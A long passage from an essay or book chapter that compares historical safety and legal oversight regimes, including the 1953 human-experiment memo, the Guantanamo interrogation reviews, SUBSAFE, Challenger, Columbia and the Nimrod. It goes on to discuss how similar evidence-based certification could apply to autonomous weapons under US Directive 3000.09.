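The scientists who advised on the early nuclear programmes could rarely point to a rule that officials were breaking. Military doctors gained such a rule in 1953, when the Pentagon adopted strict conditions for experiments on people, and in 2002 military lawyers could cite a federal statute against torture. Researchers and interrogators went against these rules anyway, for different reasons.

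### The 1953 memorandum on human experiments

In the early 1950s the armed services wanted to run tests on people of defences against atomic, biological and chemical weapons. The Armed Forces Medical Policy Council, which advised the secretary of defense, thought there was no other realistic way to test the defences and proposed following the Nuremberg Code. American judges had set out the code in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors of lethal experiments on prisoners. Some of the Pentagon's other medical advisers opposed any written policy because they thought the profession's unwritten ethics were enough and feared that a document would draw attention to legal questions.

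Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sided with the council. His memorandum of 26 February 1953, *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research*, repeated most of the code. Subjects had to consent voluntarily, knowing the experiment's purpose and dangers, and could withdraw. The scientist in charge had to stop if continuing seemed likely to injure, disable or kill them. Wilson added that subjects must consent in writing before a witness, and that the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force must approve each experiment in writing before it began. The memorandum therefore gave both the power to approve experiments and the duty to stop them to people who wanted the results.

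Wilson addressed the memorandum to the three service secretaries. The Pentagon kept it Top Secret until 1975, so a doctor without the right clearance could not read the conditions he was supposed to meet, and a soldier could not know that he was entitled to a written form and a witness. The Army's chief of staff passed the policy down in his own memorandum later in 1953, but it is unclear how many researchers outside the services ever heard of it.

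Secrecy explains only part of the failure. At least some people in the Army's chemical programme knew the rule, but nobody independent of the experimenters checked that they followed it. The National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993) describes a meeting at Edgewood Arsenal, the Army's chemical warfare centre in Maryland, where participants discussed possible guidelines based on the code. The meeting took place in March 1953, within weeks of Wilson's memorandum. Yet in 1958 Army researchers in Maryland secretly gave LSD to James Stanley, a sergeant who had volunteered for what he believed was a test of protective clothing. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to join a follow-up study. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that he could not sue for damages.

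In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to study radiation experiments done on people between 1944 and 1974. Its *ACHRE Report*, published the next year, found that the government had sponsored several thousand such experiments, most of them to advance medical science. According to the committee's *Executive Summary*, the Pentagon and other agencies recognised early that research needed the subject's consent, but there was little evidence of consent rules or practices except in research on healthy people. Doctors commonly used their patients as subjects without telling them. Many of these cases did not breach Wilson's memorandum, which covered only research on defence against three kinds of weapon.

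The committee also found that the government had been fairly successful at limiting the physical risk of experiments with radioactive tracers. These limits probably worked better than the consent rule because researchers had to get most radioactive isotopes from the Atomic Energy Commission, which would not supply them until committees had examined the proposed doses. Nothing similar stopped researchers who ignored the consent rule.

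### Boards that must approve research first

A similar requirement for consent came from civilian medicine. On 8 February 1966 the US Surgeon General told institutions with Public Health Service grants that a committee of the researcher's colleagues had to review the subjects' rights, the method of obtaining consent, and the risks and benefits before an experiment could begin. In 1972 reporters revealed that the same health service had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Congress and the federal health department turned prior review into binding rules in 1974. The Pentagon adopted the common federal version of these rules in 1991, according to the Department of Defense's *Protection of Human Subjects in Research* (1994).

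Under that version, a board of at least five people, including at least one with no other connection to the institution, must approve a study before it starts. The institution's leaders may block a study the board has approved but may not approve one it has rejected. The board can also suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The rule is published, so any subject can read it.

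These boards have seldom had to resist a determined political leader, because few medical studies matter much to one. The stakes were higher in December 1990, when the Pentagon was preparing for war with Iraq and wanted to protect troops with drugs that regulators had not approved for that use. The Food and Drug Administration wrote a new rule that let it waive the requirement for troops' consent where obtaining it was not feasible. Congress later allowed only the president to grant such waivers, which makes it clear who is responsible for them.

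### The request for harsher interrogation, 2002

On 11 October 2002 Major General Michael Dunlavey, who commanded the intelligence task force at the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, asked for permission to use harsher interrogation methods. President Bush had decided in February that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war did not apply to the conflict with al-Qaeda, although he ordered humane treatment as a matter of policy. Dunlavey's list of 18 methods included hooding, stripping, painful postures, exploiting fear of dogs, and using a wet towel and dripping water to make a prisoner feel he was suffocating. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) traces several of these methods to courses that train American troops to withstand illegal interrogation by an enemy.

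Dunlavey's lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, wrote a supporting legal brief over a holiday weekend. She concluded that the methods were lawful but that some would breach the military code's ban on assault, so she suggested giving interrogators permission or immunity in advance. The Marine Corps replied that it knew of no authority to permit a crime beforehand. Beaver told the committee that she had asked a senior lawyer for help, received no comments, and expected more experienced lawyers to review her work.

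In early November all four services called for a fuller legal review. The Army's lawyers wrote that the wet towel and the threats of death appeared to be clear violations of the torture statute. The Navy's reply was milder and supported developing "a range of advanced counter-resistance techniques". Captain Jane Dalton, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then started her own review. She testified that the chairman, General Richard Myers, told her to stop because William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, wanted the review ended. One reason was a concern that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. Neither man recalled this, though they did not dispute her account. Dalton said it was the only time anyone had told her to stop analysing a request.

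On 27 November Haynes sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a single page recommending 15 of the 18 methods. When investigators later asked what written legal opinion he had relied on, he cited only Beaver's. Rumsfeld approved the recommendation on 2 December. Interrogators had begun using an aggressive plan on one prisoner, Mohammed al-Khatani, more than a week earlier.

Haynes told investigators that the Pentagon's leaders felt the decision was taking too long. They had some reason for urgency, since they suspected that Khatani had been meant to take part in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and feared further attacks. But Haynes's one-page memo did not address the services' legal concerns, so Feaver's argument that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong is a poor defence of Rumsfeld's decision.

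### Mora's unsigned memorandum

Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, was a civilian with no responsibility for interrogations. In *Statement for the Record*, a memorandum for the Navy's inspector general, Mora (2004) writes that the head of the Navy's criminal investigators told him on 17 December 2002 that agents at Guantanamo had learned of abuse. By Mora's account, the Army's general counsel then showed him Rumsfeld's approval and said that he and his deputy had tried to stop it.

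Mora took the document to Haynes on 20 December and asked what its wording allowed, including whether interrogators could lock a man in a dark cell for a month. Mora assumed that overworked officials had made a mistake, and he left on a family holiday confident that Haynes would correct it. When he returned in January, the approval was still in force. At their next meeting, Haynes said that some officials thought the methods were necessary for a few prisoners who might know about planned attacks.

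Over the following days Mora took his objections to one of Rumsfeld's aides, other general counsels and senior uniformed lawyers. On 15 January 2003 he delivered an unsigned memorandum to Haynes's office, in which he called most of the harsher methods unlawful. He told Haynes he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard definitively that the methods were being suspended. Rumsfeld withdrew his approval the same day.

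Mora had no authority to approve or stop the policy, but he could leave a signed objection in the files, where a court or a congressional committee might find it and blame Rumsfeld. The memorandum may only have hastened a change that was already coming, since Haynes had told Mora on 10 January that Rumsfeld knew of his concerns and that modifications were likely.

Rumsfeld's withdrawal of his approval applied only to Guantanamo. Interrogators in Afghanistan already knew what he had approved, and nine days after the withdrawal a military lawyer there wrote a memorandum recommending the removal of clothing. Units in Iraq later adopted rules based on the Afghan ones. Other commands had easily picked up the permission without also receiving Mora's objections to it.

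### The Justice Department's opinion

Rumsfeld also ordered a working group to study which methods the Pentagon should allow. Mary Walker, the Air Force's general counsel, led the group, which included lawyers from the services. Haynes meanwhile asked for an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that interprets the law for the executive branch. The group soon learned that this opinion would be its definitive legal guidance. John Yoo, who wrote it, had also worked on an August 2002 opinion that limited the definition of physical torture to pain as intense as that of organ failure or death, so the new opinion's conclusion was predictable to anyone who had read the earlier one.

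In January 2003, Mora told Walker that Yoo's draft opinion was "fundamentally in error". She answered that she disagreed and believed Haynes did too. According to Mora, the group's leaders began rejecting contributions that did not conform to the opinion. In February, Mora asked Yoo whether the president could order torture. Yoo said yes, adding that his job was to state the law and that Mora's objection was a matter of policy. Yoo's final version, dated 14 March 2003, held that criminal laws such as the torture statute did not apply to certain military interrogations.

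The services' top uniformed lawyers put their concerns in writing in February and March. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2006* (2005) reprints six of their memoranda, which differ on the law more than one might expect.

| Lawyer | Position on the law | Main warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major General Jack Rives, Air Force | The Justice Department's opinions "are to be followed", but several are contentious | Some methods are assault on their face, and a later administration might prosecute |
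| Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, Navy | Accepted in February that the torture statute did not apply to these prisoners | Americans may reject practices that are technically legal |
| Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler, Marine Corps | The Justice Department's opinion does not consider the military code | Enemies may treat captured Americans worse |
| Major General Thomas Romig, Army | Doubted that courts would let a wartime president set statutes aside | Soldiers who follow orders may face prosecution |

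Lohr had taken a firmer position by March, when he wrote that all the services in the group considered one of the listed methods torture under American and international law.

Mora planned to object formally when he received the final draft for clearance. Walker's group finished its report in early April and recommended stripping, sleep deprivation and slaps, among other methods. But nobody sent the final version to the Navy, and Mora came to assume that the report had never been finished. He learned otherwise in May 2004, after hearing it mentioned in televised hearings about abuse at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq.

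The lawyers got some of what they wanted. On 16 April 2003 Rumsfeld approved 24 methods for Guantanamo and left out many of the harshest that the group had recommended. Mora later wrote that, as far as he knew, everything authorised there after January was lawful. But in the same order Rumsfeld invited commanders to request additional methods for particular prisoners. In August he approved a plan for another prisoner, Mohamedou Slahi. An FBI agent who saw a draft thought it was similar to the plan for Khatani.

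The administration had a serious argument that military lawyers should not have final authority over legal questions. The attorney general has delegated legal interpretation for the executive branch to the Office of Legal Counsel, and a government can hardly function if every service follows its own reading of a statute. Military lawyers also make mistakes, as Beaver's brief shows. Rives and Mora both accepted the office's authority, and Mora thought Yoo's opinion was more dangerous than Beaver's because it was binding.

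The argument is weaker on how Haynes used that authority. He asked for the opinion at the start, so the services' lawyers had to fit their analysis to a conclusion they could not appeal. In December 2003 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the same Justice Department office, told Haynes that the Pentagon could no longer rely on Yoo's opinion. The objectors had been right to doubt it, but they had to work under it for almost a year, and the Pentagon had to stop relying on it because the office that issued it had a new head.

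Leaders who dislike a reviewer's answer can often do what Haynes did and ask a more senior adviser with a more favourable view. This is hard to criticise because it looks like additional review and nobody has to sign an override. The practice would be harder to misuse if the senior adviser had to answer the first reviewer's objections in writing.

### What Congress changed

In October 2004 Congress barred Pentagon officials from interfering with the services' top uniformed lawyers when they give independent legal advice to the service secretaries and chiefs. The same law protects military lawyers who advise commanders in the field. The law also matters for new weapons, because the services' lawyers review their legality.

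The 2004 law protects military lawyers' ability to give advice, but does not require anyone to ask for it or follow it. When President Bush signed it, he said he would interpret it consistently with the power of the attorney general and the Pentagon's general counsel to issue opinions that bind every lawyer in the Defense Department. Under that interpretation, Haynes could have used Yoo's opinion the same way after the law passed. The law also did not protect the lawyers' jobs, and Hegseth dismissed the services' top lawyers in 2025.

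Senators Lindsey Graham, Carl Levin and John McCain had asked for the lawyers' memoranda that same October. They received the documents the following summer, and Graham had them printed in the record of the Senate debate on 25 July 2005. McCain was proposing to limit the military to the interrogation methods listed in the Army's field manual. John Warner, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, suggested letting the secretary of defense set the standards instead. McCain replied that leaving it to the secretary had caused the trouble, and cited the memoranda. Levin pointed out that anyone could read the manual, whereas Congress had spent months or years trying to obtain the secretary's orders.

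McCain's proposals became part of the Detainee Treatment Act in December 2005. The act limited interrogators to the Army manual's methods when a prisoner was in the Pentagon's custody, and barred every agency from cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The Army can still rewrite the manual, but the next edition, published in 2006, had no secret annex. The Central Intelligence Agency had to follow only the general ban, which left what counted as cruel open to interpretation. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the agency that it could lawfully keep prisoners awake for days.

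## Organisations given power to stop work, 1963–2010

The military lawyers who objected to harsher interrogation in 2002 and 2003 could delay it or embarrass the people who had approved it, but they couldn't order anyone to stop. After a disaster in 1963, the US Navy gave some of its engineers the power to stop work on submarines. NASA and Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) relied for much longer on safety staff who lacked that power.

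### Submarine safety after *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people aboard. About 3,000 of her pipe joints had to withstand full sea pressure. During her last shipyard visit, inspectors had tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that testing did not delay the ship, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been below standard. According to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), the Navy never established the exact cause but believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the pipes carrying the air needed to empty the ballast tanks.

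Within two months the Navy created a submarine safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to surface if water gets in. Other offices deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The narrow scope lets engineers mark on diagrams exactly which parts the rules cover, so a manager can't easily argue that a particular valve is somebody else's responsibility.

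Anyone who works on those parts must leave a signed record, such as a weld form or the result of a pressure test. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence. Sullivan told Congress that without them there is no basis for certification, "no matter who did the work or how well ...". This is expensive, but it means that the people who want the submarine at sea must show that it meets the requirements, and an inspector with doubts doesn't have to prove that it is unsafe.

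Three separate offices take part in certification. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the standards and decides on waivers, and a safety and quality assurance office audits the work. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the manager presents the evidence to a certifying official in the presence of the other two offices, which must both agree before the official signs. Any participant can stop the process until a problem is resolved. For a new submarine, the certifying official is the executive in charge of submarine programmes, who has a stake in the outcome, so the protection comes from requiring the other two offices to agree.

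The auditors check individual submarines and the organisations that work on them, including the Navy's own headquarters. The Navy did not set up the independent safety office until September 1985, 22 years after *Thresher* was lost. It did so during a review of the whole programme, which found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The certification rules had been in force throughout, and no political leader had attacked them.

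Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, about one every three years. By 2003 it had lost only one more, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a space shuttle, presents SUBSAFE as one of three models for NASA to study.

The comparison is less impressive when limited to flooding, the kind of accident SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. Other ships rammed and sank two of the earlier submarines, *S-51* and *S-4*, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)*, and better pipe joints would not have saved them. Between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, the Navy lost one submarine to a battery fire, one to a collision, and *Thresher* to flooding. At that rate of one flooding loss in about 18 years, the Navy would have expected 40/18, or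 about 2.2, in the next 40 years. If such losses happened independently and at random, the chance of having none was e^−2.2, or about 11%. A single accident is a very poor basis for estimating a rate, but the calculation suggests that luck could explain more of the record than the totals imply.

Operational pressure could still delay safety work. The Navy postponed much of the submarine *Scorpion*'s SUBSAFE work to shorten her time in the yard, and limited how deep she could dive in the meantime. Sullivan says the programme would not have prevented her loss, though investigators have never agreed on the cause.

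### Naval Reactors

The Navy's nuclear engines come under a different organisation, Naval Reactors, which Admiral Hyman Rickover founded in 1948 and ran for almost 34 years. It designs and buys the reactors, trains the crews and sets the safety standards, so the same people build the machinery and judge its safety. Admiral Bowman, then its director, defended this arrangement to Congress in 2003 in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*. He wanted safety to be part of everyone's job, not imposed from outside by "a segregated safety department". His headquarters had only about 380 people, about 50 of whom reported directly to him. He received a copy of every recommended action before it went out, and when his staff disagreed they brought him both sides.

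Naval Reactors is independent mainly of the officers who command ships and the managers who build them. Its director holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department, so an admiral who wanted to relax a reactor limit would be dealing with someone who also answers to a civilian department. Navy promotion boards twice passed Rickover over in the early 1950s, which would have forced him to retire, but senators pressed the Navy until it promoted him.

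President Reagan's administration retired Rickover in 1982 but kept the powers of his office. Reagan's executive order, reprinted in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires a director with technical experience in naval nuclear propulsion, appointed for eight years with the president's approval. The director reports to the Navy's top admiral and, through other officials, to the secretary of energy, and has direct access to the secretaries of the Navy and energy. A later president could have revoked the order without Congress, so in 1984 Congress provided that it would remain in force "until changed by law".

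The eight-year term protects the director less than it seems to, because the secretaries of energy and the Navy can agree to end it early, and the order doesn't require them to give a cause. The president can dismiss either secretary. A president could therefore replace the director, but would need both departments to cooperate and could not abolish the director's powers without Congress.

By 2003 Naval Reactors had more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. It is hard to know how much the director's legal position contributed to this record, because Naval Reactors also chose its people individually, trained them for years and used conservative designs with spare components. Bowman quoted Rickover's warning that no one element would work without the others.

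### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because legislators suspected that the armed services graded their own weapons too leniently. The Pentagon had opposed the idea, and the post stayed empty until John Krings, a former test pilot, took it in 1985.

The director cannot veto full-rate production, the stage at which a manufacturer starts building a weapon in large numbers. By law, a major weapon cannot enter that stage until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on it to the defence secretary and the defence committees of Congress. The report must state whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Even if the report is damning, the secretary can approve full-rate production immediately after receiving it.

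The Sergeant York gun, which had two radar-guided cannon on a tank chassis, was the new office's first well-known case. The Army wanted it to protect armoured units from helicopters and aircraft, and had started buying it before completing realistic tests. After trials in 1985, Krings reported that the gun did not protect troops adequately in simulated combat and was too often out of action, although it improved on the older gun in some respects. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion.

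Weinberger made that decision himself, and he had other reasons for it. The press had mocked the gun for years, and newer Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond its range. Krings's report gave him independent evidence to use against the Army, which still wanted the weapon. A secretary who wanted the gun could have continued the programme despite the report.

The Pentagon can also avoid the production rule by delaying the decision it applies to. It approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter only in March 2024, after the manufacturer had delivered more than 990 aircraft. In 2004 President George W. Bush's administration placed missile interceptors in Alaska before they had gone through operational testing, and treated the system as still in development. The director could criticise both programmes in reports to Congress, but the Pentagon cut the office's staff by about half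 in 2025, leaving fewer testers to write such reports.

### The *Challenger* launch decision, 1986

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the space shuttle's two booster rockets. Hot gas eroded the rings on several flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, failed to fix the joint and eventually treated it as an acceptable risk. After a launch in unusually cold weather in January 1985, engineers discovered that gas had got past the first ring and reached the second, the backup.

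On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing before *Challenger*'s launch the next morning. They raised the problem with NASA at about 5:45 p.m. Eastern time and arranged a longer call for the evening.

That call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people in Utah, at the launch site in Florida, and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama responsible for the boosters. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which its boosters had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, attacked the reasoning and asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" The engineer Roger Boisjoly said he knew cold made things worse but had no data showing by how much.

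At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's managers asked for a private discussion. A senior vice president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers then voted, without the engineers, to reverse the recommendation. When they came back on the line at about 11 p.m., a Marshall official asked whether anyone had anything to add, and nobody spoke. The call ended at 11:15 p.m., and half an hour later Thiokol faxed its signed approval to NASA.

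At about 5 a.m., Mulloy told William Lucas, the head of Marshall, about the dispute. Lucas did not tell the senior officials in charge of the launch. He later said the "reporting chain" did not require him to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. *Challenger* lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

The officials who gave the final approval did not know about the 53°F recommendation or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that they would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Nobody had thought to invite any of NASA's safety staff to the evening call. There were rumours that the White House had wanted *Challenger* in orbit for the president's State of the Union address that night, but the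 commission found no evidence of outside pressure.

Thiokol had something close to a sign-off, because Marshall wanted its written approval. But NASA was a vital customer, and the company was unwilling to take the blame for a delay. Its evidence was also weaker than it looks in hindsight, since gas had leaked past a seal on a warm day too. Mulloy was entitled to ask hard questions about the data, but it was a mistake to treat poor data as a reason to launch. Under SUBSAFE's rule, *Challenger* would not have launched, because nobody could prove that the joint would seal in such cold.

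### *Columbia*, 2003

NASA created a safety office at its headquarters in July 1986. The presidential commission had wanted the office's head to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA did not grant it. Safety staff at the field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. By 2003 the shuttle programme in effect decided how much safety work to buy. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an outside task force had warned in 2002 that no independent safety office could halt a critical part of a mission, and had proposed giving such an office one of three "keys" needed for a launch.

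A piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Foam had fallen on many flights, so managers regarded it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They asked a team analysing the impact to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, although the team needed the pictures to assess the damage. The team also relied on a computer model for an impact 400 times outside its validated range. *Columbia* broke up on its return on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

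Safety representatives attended the important meetings this time, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they "simply listened and concurred". They had no analysis of their own to challenge the managers with, so even the power to stop the mission might have been of little use.

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. It would write the shuttle's technical standards, have sole power to grant waivers from them, decide which events counted as abnormal, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, as Warwick reported for Flight International. The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, told Congress that he wanted a process that would still work "when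 cost and schedule pressures have resumed", according to SpaceNews.

NASA reorganised its technical oversight. The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety both refused to endorse the next shuttle launch because foam could still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their arguments and overruled both officials. They recorded their objections but did not appeal, since the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely. Griffin's decision was risky, but unlike in 1986, the decision-maker knew the risk and everyone knew who had taken it.

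### The RAF Nimrod, 2006

An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire near Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in flight. All 14 men aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

Unlike NASA in 1986, Britain's Ministry of Defence had paid for a formal safety review. Between 2001 and 2005 BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod, prepared a safety case, a document meant to list the aircraft's hazards and show that each was under control. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, reported in 2009 that BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified while presenting the work as complete. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, endorsed it anyway, and the ministry's project team failed to check it properly. They all assumed that the Nimrod was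 safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

The leader of the ministry's project team was responsible for airworthiness as well as cost and delivery, at a time when defence chiefs wanted to cut logistics costs by a fifth. Haddon-Cave wanted airworthiness regulation to be independent of the people who buy and fly military aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in April 2010. The authority writes the safety rules, audits compliance and certifies aircraft. Named senior officers, called duty holders, are personally accountable for the risk to life from flying and must halt flights if that risk becomes unacceptable. But the authority is part of the ministry and has no statute of its own, so ministers could weaken it without asking Parliament.

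### How much the structure explains

The case for independent technical authority is persuasive, but the evidence is weaker than the Columbia Accident Investigation Board implied. The board chose its model organisations because they had good records, and did not look for organisations with similar structures that had failed. Its third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and certifies in a letter that each is ready to launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches and 14.6% for commercial ones, but did not adjust for differences between the rockets.

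Independence was not enough to ensure a sound review of the Nimrod. QinetiQ was a separate company, yet it endorsed a document full of unfinished work. SUBSAFE's auditors inspect both the submarine and the paperwork, which makes that kind of failure less likely. The comparison suggests that a reviewer needs enough staff and access to test the evidence, as well as the right to reject it.

Navy leaders also had strong reasons to want SUBSAFE to succeed. Many had served in submarines, and the designers and senior managers often join sea trials. In the first section's illustration, q is high for them because they expect to bear a large share of the harm. Political leaders who want an autonomous weapon quickly may be thousands of miles from any accident, and its victims may be foreign civilians. Submarine engineers have had to deal with budget cuts, and Sullivan warned in 2003 that "mandated downsizing"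 threatened the Navy's ability to oversee the work, but they have seldom had to resist a president who wanted a vessel at sea against their advice.

### Applying the model to AI

The rule that evidence must come before certification could transfer to military AI fairly easily. Suppose a company wants to field the tank-hunting drone from the first section. A reviewer could demand a signed record of the software version tested, the terrain and weather the drone flew in, and every target it misidentified. If any of this were missing, the company would have to wait. Unlike NASA's engineers, whose managers asked them for proof of danger, the reviewer would not need to prove that the drone was dangerous.

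The Navy's model for controlling waivers could also be applied to military AI. It would give at least the technical part of the deputy defense secretary's waiver power to engineers who are not responsible for delivering the weapon on time. An elected leader could still overrule them, as Griffin did, but would have to do so openly.

SUBSAFE's reliance on a stable design is harder to copy. When a shipyard repairs a certified pipe, the Navy can check only the parts the work affected. Retraining the drone's recognition software can change how it responds to many kinds of images, including ones unrelated to the reason for the update. The testers must then repeat most of their work or accept evidence about the previous version. Freezing the software would solve this problem, but the drone would adapt more slowly when the enemy changed its camouflage.

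AI also lacks a good equivalent of a pipe's pressure limit. If the drone made no mistakes in 300 independent trials, a statistician could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. But that holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to create different ones. Reviewers would then be in much the same position as Boisjoly, who knew that the cold was outside his experience but could not say how dangerous it was.

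The Navy had a partial answer to this problem in 1963. It let submarines go to sea before engineers understood what had happened to *Thresher*, but limited how deep they could dive and lifted the limit for each one only after certifying it. A reviewer could similarly allow the drone to attack only in the terrain and weather in which testers had tried it, and extend that permission as they gathered more evidence.

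## The US review process for autonomous weapons and military AI, 2012–2024

Like SUBSAFE, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons hold a weapon back until officials have seen evidence about it, but unlike SUBSAFE, they let one of the Pentagon's own political leaders grant exceptions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a revision in January 2023. The tank-hunting drone from the first section would have gone through a somewhat different process under each version.

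### Whether the drone needs senior review

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies only to weapon systems and excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and mines. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was responsible for the directive, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

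Much military AI probably falls outside the directive because it only gives advice. A program that studied satellite images and recommended tanks for a pilot to bomb would need no senior review, even if the pilot followed every recommendation. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a new definition of "weapon system" would be needed to cover the whole chain from finding a target to striking it.

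The drone is armed, so the directive applies, but it could qualify for one of four exemptions. A semi-autonomous version that chased only tanks an operator had picked would be exempt if it had no autonomous mode. A version that could only jam the tanks' radios would also be exempt, because jamming is a non-lethal attack on equipment.

The other two exemptions cover defensive weapons that target equipment but not people. These weapons may defend a base or a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack, but an operator must supervise them and be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 text exempted them only if people were at the same site, where they could switch off a faulty weapon by hand. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the revision dropped this condition.

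The revision also exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and it does not limit them to sudden or massed attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work" (*DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, 2023). He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for protection. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval of the weapon. The Army could perhaps make the same argument for the tank-hunting drone by mounting it on an uncrewed truck and saying it protects the truck. The 2012 text would have required senior approval.

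The directive doesn't say who decides whether an exemption applies. Since 2023 it has required the under secretary for acquisition to make programmes document the decision, which Scharre compares to adding a box to check. A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise, but only if the organisation developing the weapon asks. The word "defending" leaves a programme manager much more room for interpretation than SUBSAFE's engineers have, who can settle a similar argument by looking at a diagram of the submarine.

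### Approval before development

Suppose the drone attacks any tank of a particular model that it finds, so no exemption fits. The company can still build and fly prototypes without senior approval. Horowitz said that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T", the science and technology work that comes before formal development. The policy and research under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve the drone before formal development starts, which for a large programme is at Milestone B.

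Reviewers mostly judge designs and plans, since the finished weapon does not exist yet. The design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Pentagon has kept since 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and that the requirement does not mean manual control of the weapon. An officer might satisfy it by studying an area, concluding that the only tanks there belong to the enemy, and launching a drone to attack tanks there for an hour, without having to see the one it destroys.

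The drone must also complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for input. The 2012 directive required only a time limit. The approvers must check that the design and the plan for using the drone account for "risks to non-targets", such as a farmer's tractor that resembles a tank from above. Scharre considers this check an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing.

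### Approval before fielding

Once engineers have built the drone, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary on the panel. The three approvers now need evidence that the drone works "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions", which for a tank-hunter would include decoys and camouflage. Trained operators must understand its limitations. Testers must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a way to detect changes in the drone's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

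The revised directive lowered the standard of proof. In 2012 testing had to "ensure" that a weapon would function as anticipated, but now it must "provide sufficient confidence". The change is partly justified, since no finite number of trials can ensure how software will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it. But the revision also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", without giving a number. Carl Walske's 1968 standards gave Sandia's engineers a number they could measure an old bomb against. Without one, a reviewer who thinks a weapon is too dangerous must first argue about what is acceptable. The directive does make the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, which would help if they were strict and public.

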